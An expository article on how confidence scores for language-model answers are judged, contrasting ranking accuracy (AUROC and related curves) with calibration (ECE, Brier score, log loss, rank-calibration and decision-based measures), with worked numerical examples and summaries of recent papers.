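# Ranking accuracy and calibration in language model outputs

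## Ordering answers by confidence and stating the right probability

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of its answers to questions are wrong, and these often read as fluently as the right ones. A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely an answer is to be right, and it doesn't have to behave like a probability.

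Confidence scores can be judged by their ranking accuracy and their calibration. Ranking accuracy, which many papers call discrimination, is how reliably right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Someone who has time to check only ten answers out of a hundred needs good ranking to choose which ten. Deciding whether an answer is safe enough to act on requires calibration, because the decision depends on the probability itself.

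### Where the scores come from

Early studies mostly measured confidence using token probabilities. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it produced gives a probability for the whole answer. Long answers would score low just because of their length, so researchers usually take a per-token average. But developers train language models to predict the next token, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out, and that is a different task from estimating whether a finished answer is correct.

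A prompt can also ask the model for a percentage. This works even when the developer exposes only the text, but the percentages tend to cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5 and that wrong answers also received high confidences.

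Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a percentage by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) summarizes the idea behind this method, which is that a confident model should produce stable answers. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

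A probe is another source of confidence scores. It is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) and estimates whether the answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A method called P(True) falls somewhere between these sources. The prompt asks whether the answer just given is correct, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "yes".

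These sources can give very different scores to the same answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared the ranking accuracy of four of them on one set of conversations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the start, stated confidence scored 0.564, while answer likelihood, a probe and P(True) were all near 0.85. After a user had tried to persuade the model, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and likelihood fell to 0.630. A claim that a model "is calibrated" or "ranks well" is therefore incomplete without specifying which score was used.

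### What each property requires

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated when a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers. A single answer marked 70% is either right or wrong, and that result alone doesn't show whether 70% was the correct probability. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

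More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the standard reference, found that a small, old image classifier had confidences close to its accuracy, while modern networks were more accurate but poorly calibrated.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain ranking accuracy as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. The share of these bets won, counting ties as half a win, is AUROC, the standard measure of ranking accuracy. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

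AUROC depends only on which answers receive higher confidence, not on how much higher, so a model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, adding the same amount to every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged, but the scores may no longer match the model's accuracy.

### One example with four answers

Suppose a model answers four questions, two correctly and two incorrectly. Here are four ways of scoring them.

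| Scores of the two right answers | Scores of the two wrong answers | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99, .98 | .97, .96 | perfect | badly overconfident |
| .5, .5 | .5, .5 | none | exact |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | perfect | exact |
| .1, .1 | .9, .9 | reversed | badly wrong |

In the top row, both right answers score higher than both wrong ones, so the ranking is perfect. But the average confidence is 97.5%, and only half the answers are right. A user who needs the best two of the four can rely on these scores, but one who acts on every answer above 95% will act on all four and be wrong half the time.

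A constant score of .5 is calibrated when half of the answers are right, but it can't rank them because every answer gets the same score. Scoring every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 gives both calibration and perfect ranking, but real scores hardly ever separate right from wrong without exception. Calibrated scores on real questions mostly lie between 0 and 1, so some of the answers marked 80% must be wrong.

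Calibration has to hold at each level of confidence separately, so comparing average confidence with average accuracy is not enough to test it. In the bottom row, both are .5, even though the answers marked 10% are always right and the answers marked 90% are always wrong.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, make the same argument with two answers, one wrong and one right. Scoring both at .5 matches the 50% success rate but doesn't rank the right answer above the wrong one. Scoring the wrong answer .9 and the right one .99 ranks them correctly, but the scores are far too high for that success rate.

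Real data show milder versions of this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) plotted confidence separately for right and wrong answers and found that the two distributions largely overlapped on some datasets, though a model can still be calibrated on average when this happens. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a behavioral measure based on consensus, and a signal from inside the network. Their average gaps between confidence and accuracy were 3.6, 4.3 and 3.7 percentage points, too close together to tell apart. The main difference was in resolution, which is how much the real success rate varies between a signal's high and low scores. The consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is a little loose because the pooled figures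 cover different questions for different signals, but calibration alone would not have shown this difference.

### Three things called ranking

The four-answer example ranks answers to different questions. Most papers measure this kind of ranking, which suits a user who wants to know which of many answers to trust. "Ranking" can also refer to two other tasks, and doing well at one of the three is only weak evidence of doing well at the others.

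A program that samples thirty solutions to a math problem and has to return one needs to rank answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this differs from ranking answers across questions. The example has two questions with ten responses each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, which looks excellent. Within each question, AUROC is 0.5 because every response has the same score, so the score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help the program pick a right response to either.

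Zhou and colleagues tested four measures based on token probabilities on five models, using math and science questions. For every combination of model and measure, the scores distinguished between questions better than between responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures ranked responses to the same question at close to chance level.

The gap also affects calibration. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of .95 on every easy answer and .05 on every hard one is perfectly calibrated and ranks well across questions, but is useless for choosing among candidate answers to the same question. They then looked for the effect in nine models on four datasets, weighting each candidate answer's vote by its confidence. After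 a standard rescaling, the best-calibrated score was a plain yes-or-no verdict from the model, with an average calibration error of half a percentage point. It was also the worst at telling right from wrong within a question, scoring the right answer higher in 52.2% of pairs. P(True) had a calibration error of 3 points but scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs. With ten samples per question, weighting the votes by P(True) took 46% less computation than an unweighted vote of equal accuracy, while weighting by the yes-or-no verdict took 10% less.

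*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a simulation in which a score based only on question difficulty, ignoring the answers, did well on both calibration and ranking accuracy. A score can therefore do well on both measures even if it would stay the same for a different answer to the same question.

The remaining sense of ranking is ordering items by level, for instance putting a critical harm above a minor one. The number is then a rating, and there may be no right or wrong answer to attach a probability to. Such ratings often come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades texts. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine a worker with paralegal experience grading five AI-written summaries of legal cases from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means acceptable. The worker gives the summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge's order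 matches the worker's exactly, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. This is a scale error, in which the order is right but the levels are wrong. It resembles the overconfident row of the table, except that a rating of 4 can't be checked against a frequency.

### Ranking accuracy and task accuracy

Task accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. It is 50% in every row of the table, regardless of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that two models that are each right 90% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness if one gives its errors low confidence and the other gives them the same confidence as its correct answers.

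*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, uses AUROC because it compares right answers with wrong ones, so the share of right answers does not affect it. A model that is right 30% of the time can score 1, and one that is right 95% of the time can score 0.5. However, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, list AUROC among the measures that can be confounded with how good the model is at the task. Both positions seem defensible. The formula ignores the share of right answers, but a stronger model also makes different errors, probably on harder questions, and those may be easier or harder to spot. Comparing AUROC between two confidence scores for the same answers is therefore cleaner than comparing it between two models.

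### Other uses of the word "calibration"

Readers who search the literature for "calibration" will find papers that use the word in other senses. Sometimes it means a method for correcting probabilities rather than a property of them, an ambiguity that *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) mentions in a footnote. That ambiguity is harmless, but other uses of the word can mislead.

*Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called sequence likelihood calibration. It generates several candidate texts for each input, scores each by its similarity to a reference text, and trains the model further so that better candidates get higher probability. In the terms used above, this is ranking within one question. The method does not check whether texts with probability *p* are good a fraction *p* of the time.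 The "rank-calibration" of Huang and colleagues also concerns order. It requires that lower uncertainty go with better output on average, and it applies to scores on any numerical range.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses "calibration" to mean removing a bias toward certain labels. In one example, GPT-3 was prompted to classify film reviews and given "N/A" in place of a review, yet it assigned 61.8% probability to "Positive". The paper's "contextual calibration" rescales the label probabilities so that this empty input gives each label equal probability. A footnote distinguishes this goal from matching confidence to accuracy. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) still uses the word this way, applying the same procedure to models that choose among ordered labels.

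In the film-review work, GPT-3 ranked the reviews well with one prompt, but its probabilities for "Positive" were too high. As a result, it misclassified many negative reviews at the usual cutoff of 50%. Raising the cutoff to 68% would have made the classifier 94% accurate.

### Three claims about the link

That case might suggest that ranking is the hard part and calibration follows, which could mean any of three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that any score that ranks well also states the right probabilities, but the scores .99, .98, .97 and .96 are a counterexample. A weaker claim is that a score that ranks well needs only a simple correction. For those four scores, it is enough to turn .98 and above into 1 and everything lower into 0, though finding this rule requires labelled answers, and the rule must also hold for answers nobody has labelled yet. No rule that uses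 only the score can make a constant .5 rank answers. The third claim is that models and methods that rank better also tend to be better calibrated, perhaps because the same training improves both. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

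## How ranking and calibration are measured

Measures of ranking and calibration both use a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. For example, suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 65% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 75% confidence, and three of those are right.

### Measures of ranking

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

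AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 3 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 8. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (3 + 5) ÷ 21, or 0.38. That is worse than chance, which is 0.5, because the answers marked 75% are wrong more often than those marked 65%.

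AUROC gives every pair the same weight, so it can hide a fault in the part of the ranking that a user cares about. Suppose 300 answers are split equally into low, middle and high confidence bands, and the shares of correct answers are 10%, 95% and 85% respectively. AUROC is 0.86, even though the most confident answers are less reliable than those in the middle band.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) suits a search for rare cases, such as the errors of a strong model. A user flags every answer below some confidence cutoff. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the cutoff catches. Raising the cutoff step by step traces the curve:

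AUPRC = sum over cutoffs of (increase in recall × precision at that cutoff)

When wrong answers are the positive class, a random score has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) about equal to the share of wrong answers. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore a strong result for a model that errs 5% of the time but no better than chance for one that errs 30% of the time. Treating right answers as the positive class also changes the value, so a paper has to state which class it used.

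A risk-coverage curve describes a system that gives an answer only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of answers it keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. The accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The area under it is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher is better. In the ten-answer case, rejecting the five least confident answers lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%, which again shows the poor ranking. The areas under both curves depend heavily on how good the model is at the task. Huang and colleagues point out that if nearly all its answers are good, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is high for any confidence score.

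Some tasks have graded quality instead of right and wrong answers, and there researchers can use rank correlations. Spearman's correlation replaces every score and every grade by its position in the order. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an answer's two positions and n is the number of answers. Kendall's correlation counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

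Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relation. They are poorly suited to answers marked only right or wrong, because two right answers or two wrong answers tie on quality, and Kendall's formula counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement. If half of a large set of answers are right, even a perfect ranking has a τ of only about 0.5. Dividing only by the number of pairs with one right and one wrong answer gives 2 × AUROC − 1, which provides the same information as AUROC.

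### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against stated confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Because few answers share the same score, the usual diagram groups scores into bins and draws one point per bin. A point based on five answers then looks the same as one based on five hundred. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* by drawing larger points for bins with more answers.

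Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The same ten answers and confidence scores can produce different ECEs depending on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, the answers marked 65% and 75% fall into different bins. The answers marked 65% are 80% accurate and those marked 75% are 60% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in both bins and the ECE is 0.15. With two bins that meet at 50%, all ten answers fall into the upper bin. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0.

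ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Madrid-García and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a model that is usually right can get a deceptively low ECE by giving every answer the same high confidence.

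Another fault of ECE, which remains even without bins, is that tiny changes in a model's scores can change it sharply. A model that marks every answer 50% and is right half the time has an ECE of 0. If the score of every right answer rises to 50.1% and that of every wrong one falls to 49.9%, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because all the answers marked 50.1% are right and all those marked 49.9% are wrong.

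In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023) remove the jump by averaging errors over nearby scores. At each point on the confidence scale, their method averages the errors (outcome minus score), weighted by a bell curve centered on that point. Smooth ECE is the average size of this smoothed error across the scores. In the example, right and wrong answers have such similar scores that their errors cancel, and smooth ECE stays near 0.

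The width of the bell curve matters as much as the width of a bin, so a rule sets it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the width must equal the smooth ECE it produces, and that binary search can find this width. The review also distinguishes this measure from another with the same name, which uses a fixed width of 0.01.

The Brier score needs no bins or smoothing:

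Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 leads to an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 0.9 leads to 0.25. The ten answers above have a Brier score of about 0.22. Assigning 70% to every answer would have lowered it to 0.21, so the model's varied probabilities made its score worse. The Brier score's weakness is that it mixes calibration, ranking and question difficulty, though a standard formula splits it into parts.

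Log loss is also a proper scoring rule. It averages a penalty over all answers, which is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated probability. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at a stated probability of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite, so a single wrong answer makes the average for the whole test infinite unless the analyst caps the probabilities, and the score then depends on the cap.

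### Why ECE is hard to estimate

The ten-answer case showed that errors can cancel inside a wide bin. Narrow bins hold few answers, so their observed accuracy is noisy. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that this noise makes binned ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, observed accuracy misses 70% by 11 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average miss is about 1 point. The same calibrated model will therefore look worse on a small test set than on a large one.

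No estimator of ECE can be accurate in every situation, however large the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts an earlier proof of this to ECE with squared gaps. For example, scores might all lie very close to 0.5 but never repeat exactly. If every answer has a 50% chance of being right, the scores are calibrated and the squared ECE is about 0. If instead answers with a given exact score are always right or always wrong, in an irregular pattern, the squared ECE is about 0.25. A test set contains each score only once, so it looks the same in both cases, and any estimate must be off by at least about 0.125 in one of them.

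In practice, researchers have to assume that accuracy doesn't swing wildly between neighboring scores. This seems reasonable for most models, and Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, works well under that assumption. It sorts the answers by score and compares neighbors:

rankECE = (1 ÷ n) × sum over neighbors of (outcome − score of one) × (outcome − score of the next)

If the scores are calibrated, the errors of neighboring answers are unrelated, so their products average to zero. If scores around 80% are too high, neighboring errors there tend to both be negative, which makes their products positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE, so it may understate miscalibration but doesn't systematically exaggerate it. It uses the order of the scores only to find neighbors, so it doesn't measure ranking accuracy.

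*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a different remedy, ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This measure of calibration therefore assumes something about ranking, that more confident answers are more often correct. In the ten-answer case, accuracy falls as confidence rises, so ECESweep would stop at one bin and report an ECE of 0.

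### Few errors and faulty labels

Strong models make so few errors that their ranking accuracy is hard to measure. Madrid-García and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish medical examinations, and it got 171 right. With a single wrong answer, AUROC is the share of right answers that score higher than the wrong one. If the model had missed a different question instead, the result could have been anywhere between 0 and 1.

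The usual error bars come from the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) drew 2,000 and discarded any that contained only right or only wrong answers, since AUROC is undefined for them. With one error in 172 answers, about 37% of the draws would leave it out. All the others would contain the same wrong answer, so the error bar would be much too narrow.

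Small test sets make AUROC estimates noisy even when errors are common. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured the AUROC of stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. Its standard deviation was 7.6 points on 60 competition math problems and 1.0 on a set of 1,351 math questions. These figures come from redrawing the models' answers to the same questions, and using new questions would add more variation.

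Mistakes in the verdicts matter too. If they are random, they pull AUROC toward 0.5. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives the average shift for a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

shift ≈ (share of labels that are wrong) × |2 × AUROC − 1|

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 will appear as about 0.78 and one of 0.75 as about 0.70, so the order of the two is preserved. Wrong labels also directly distort measured calibration. If answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, a grader that misjudges a random 10% of them will count only 86% as right, and the model will look overconfident.

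Grading mistakes are a bigger problem when they are correlated with the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examines answer length as one source of this correlation. Suppose an automatic grader too often marks long answers wrong, and the confidence score is a product of token probabilities, which falls with length. Some correct long answers will then be marked wrong and also get low confidence scores because of their length, so the measured AUROC will be too high.

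For free-text answers, the way correctness is defined can change how confidence scores compare. A common method counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeds a cutoff. When Huang and colleagues varied the cutoff for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, answer likelihood looked worse than the other confidence scores at cutoffs below 0.2 and best at cutoffs above 0.8. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that overlap measures disagreed substantially with each other and with LLM judges. A researcher could improve a favored method's apparent rank by choosing the grader that suits it.

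### Ties in stated confidence

Models that state their confidence as a percentage use only a few values, which makes several of these problems worse. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Its log loss would be infinite without a cap, because it gave some wrong answers a confidence of 100.

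When most answers have one of two or three confidence values, the ECE can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. When they asked for confidence from 0 to 20 instead, the difference shrank to 0.006. Their exact figures warrant some caution because the accuracies they report are surprisingly low for these models (78% for GPT-5.2 on grade-school math problems). Round numbers can also fall exactly on an edge, so a paper has to state which bin an answer with 90% confidence belongs to. Madrid-García and colleagues put it in the lower bin.

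Ties in a model's confidence scores limit the cutoffs a user can choose. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because there was no cutoff in between.

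Ties also affect the area under the accuracy-rejection curve because they leave gaps between its measured points. Much published code joins these points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next cutoff. In the Amazon study, this choice reversed the ranking of five confidence methods. Agreement among four sampled answers ranked first with straight lines (area 0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

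Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend connecting the points on an accuracy-rejection curve with steps rather than straight lines. Steps slightly understate accuracy, since a user could split a tied group at random and get an accuracy in between. But straight lines distort the end of the curve more. Accuracy is 1 by convention once every answer has been rejected, so the line climbs toward 1 across the most confident tied group, even though rejecting random members of that group would not raise accuracy.

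Their remedy for ties uses information that the written percentage leaves out. When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to other digits as well. The method replaces each digit by its average under those probabilities:

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Suppose the model gave the tens digit a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and gave the ones digit a 100% probability of being 5. The confidence is then 10 × 8.7 + 5, or 92. The formula is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent. It also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

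On the film reviews, the number of different values rose from 8 to 630, and a user could exceed 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. Across four datasets, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 0.713 to 0.736, without extra computation. Random scores got 0.652. AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, probably because it already gives half credit for ties. ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the method ranked the answers better but left their probabilities about as inaccurate as before.

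### Rank-Calibration

Some confidence scores have no probability scale at all. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and it can exceed 100. ECE can't be applied to such numbers. AUROC can, but it needs a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. Rank-Calibration, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs neither. It requires only that expected quality fall as uncertainty rises, so an answer whose uncertainty is among the lowest 10% should have an expected quality among the highest 10%. The rank-calibration error measures departures from this rule:

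RCE = average over answers of |share of answers with equal or higher expected quality − share of answers with equal or lower uncertainty|

Huang and colleagues estimate rank-calibration error by sorting answers by uncertainty into equal-sized groups, averaging the quality within each group, and comparing the groups' order by quality with their order by uncertainty. An error of zero is perfect, and a continuous uncertainty score unrelated to quality has an error of 0.5 in theory.

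Rank-calibration error tests whether each level of confidence is ranked correctly relative to the others, which AUROC and ECE do not. In the earlier example with success rates of 10%, 95% and 85%, the top two confidence bands are in the wrong order. AUROC is still 0.86, but the rank-calibration error is 0.22. ECE depends on the confidence values assigned to the bands and would not single out the reversal.

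A score can have a low rank-calibration error and still not be useful. Suppose the more confident half of a model's answers are right 51% of the time and the other half 49%. The order is correct, so the error is 0, but AUROC is only 0.51. Estimating the error also requires grouping the answers, and noise can swap the order of two groups of nearly equal quality. The formula penalizes that swap as much as one between groups of very different quality.

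Huang and colleagues proved that rank-calibration error and expected calibration error (ECE) can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither can replace the other.

### Which decisions need a probability

The choice of measure should depend on what someone will do with the scores.

| Decision | What the scores must provide |
|---|---|
| Send the least confident 10% of answers to a reviewer | The right order |
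| Keep as many answers as possible at 98% accuracy | The right order, plus labelled answers for finding the cutoff |
| Estimate how many of 1,000 answers are wrong | Average confidence equal to accuracy |
| Act when expected benefit exceeds expected cost | Accurate probabilities around the cutoff |

When a reviewer checks the 10% of outputs with the lowest confidence, the most direct measure of ranking is the accuracy-rejection curve at a 10% rejection rate. AUROC is less direct because it also counts pairs of correct and incorrect outputs ranked far from that cutoff.

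Weighing the benefit of acting on an answer against the possible harm requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose acting on a right answer brings benefit B, acting on a wrong one does harm C, and p is the probability that the answer is right. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is above C ÷ (B + C). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the cutoff is 90%, and a score helps with the decision only if answers scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time.

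Madrid-García and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on the English versions of their examination questions. Its average confidence was 91.4%, but it was right 97.7% of the time. A cutoff of 90% kept 127 answers, all of them right, and held back 45, of which 41 were also right. With an overconfident model, the risk is that wrong answers pass the cutoff. Answers above the same cutoff from Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option, were 98.5% right on the examination and 84.6% right on harder diagnostic cases.

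Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, built a measure around this kind of decision. They named it EURO, for expected utility renormalized by the oracle, where the oracle is an ideal user who trusts every right answer and no wrong one. EURO starts from how much a user gains by trusting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and by abstaining from a wrong answer instead of trusting it. Dividing the gain from abstaining by the sum of the two gains gives the cutoff t, and the user trusts every answer that scores above t. Then

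EURO = ((1 − t) × right answers trusted + t × wrong answers rejected) ÷ ((1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers)

The result is 1 for the oracle and 0 for a user who gets every decision wrong. Averaging this result over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 gives a single number.

Suppose a model is right half the time. A constant score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0, while scores of 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one have an ECE of 0.25, where lower is better. The informative scores do better on average EURO, where higher is better, with 0.94 compared to 0.75 for the constant. At a cutoff of 0.5, the informative scores lead to perfect decisions. At 0.9, the user rejects every answer, which still gives a EURO of 0.9 because avoiding errors counts for so much at that cutoff.

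That last figure also shows that useless scores can get a high EURO, so 0.75 is not three-quarters of the way to ideal. On a task of summarizing scientific papers, almost every method that Subramani and colleagues tested, including raw token probabilities, got 0.92 at high cutoffs. The average over all cutoffs may also hide poor results at the cutoff a particular user needs.

EURO depends on both calibration and ranking, which helps in judging Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's claim that AUROC is less interpretable than calibration measures and less useful for deployment. The claim is right for anyone who derives a cutoff from costs and has no labelled answers to adjust it with. Their model could have an excellent AUROC, and they could still act on far too many or too few answers.

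Not every deployment needs calibrated probabilities. Sending the least confident answers to a reviewer, for example, requires only a ranking. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement between a few samples can take only a few values. Better calibration also may not let users accept more answers at a fixed accuracy. On an earlier medical benchmark that Madrid-García and colleagues cite, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol's but did not let users accept more answers at the same accuracy.

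## What mathematics says about the link

### How independent the two properties are

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing map, which always gives a higher score a higher output, leaves it unchanged. Such a map can make calibrated scores miscalibrated. For example, raising them to the tenth power keeps their order but turns 90% into 35% and 50% into 0.1%.

Calibration doesn't determine AUROC either. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to the base rate (the share of all answers that are right) is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

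In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) call calibration and ranking accuracy "fully orthogonal". One of their examples is a model that returns 0.5 + ε for every positive case and 0.5 − ε for every negative one, where ε is small. They describe this model as perfectly discriminative and "maximally miscalibrated".

That description is not quite right. If the positive cases are right answers and ε = 0.001, the example gives the scores of 50.1% and 49.9% used earlier to illustrate the jump in ECE, and their ECE is 0.499. The largest possible ECE is 1, which requires a score of 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one. A model with those scores also ranks as badly as possible. The example also depends on the measure, since smooth ECE is near 0 for scores of 50.1% and 49.9% when half the answers are right.

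A perfect ranking limits how large the ECE can be. If every right answer scores above every wrong one, some cutoff t separates them. The scores of right answers are at most 1 − t below 1, and the scores of wrong answers are at most t above 0. When half the answers are right, the average gap is at most 0.5. So the example is close to the worst case for a perfect ranking with a base rate of 50%, but not the worst case overall.

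Perfectly calibrated scores also can't have an AUROC below 0.5. Calibration and ranking accuracy are therefore not "fully orthogonal", although neither determines the other.

### The ranking accuracy of calibrated scores

If scores are perfectly calibrated, their AUROC can be computed from the scores alone, without knowing which answers were right. If two answers picked at random have scores p and p′, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is p(1 − p′), and the chance of the reverse is p′(1 − p). Averaged over all pairs, the chance that exactly one is right is 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score and, because the scores are calibrated, also the base rate.

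If p is higher than p′, the ranking is correct when the first answer is the right one, which is also the likelier of the two cases. The two chances differ by p − p′, so the larger one equals half their sum plus half of |p − p′|. Averaging this over all pairs and dividing by 2μ(1 − μ) gives

AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| ÷ (4μ(1 − μ))

where E|p − p′| is the average distance between two randomly chosen scores. Tied pairs count half, as they should. Since a distance can't be negative, AUROC can't fall below 0.5.

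Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 10%. The scores of two random answers differ by 0.8 half of the time and are otherwise equal, so the average difference is 0.4 and AUROC is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With 60% and 40% instead, AUROC is only 0.6. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average difference is 1/3 and AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A perfectly calibrated model can rank perfectly only if every score is 0 or 1. At any score in between, some answers are right and others are wrong, so they tie. When scores never repeat exactly, the same problem arises between answers with nearly equal scores. A calibrated model that gives any score between 0 and 1 therefore has an AUROC below 1, which is not a fault in its ranking.

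The AUROC of calibrated scores depends on the base rate as well as the spread of the scores. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) compares calibrated risks spread evenly between 0 and 2% with risks spread evenly between 49% and 51%. The spread is the same, but AUROC is 0.668 in the first population and 0.507 in the second. By symmetry, a language model that is right 99% of the time, with calibrated scores spread evenly between 98% and 100%, also gets 0.668. A difference in AUROC between a strong model and a weak one may therefore partly reflect their accuracy, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

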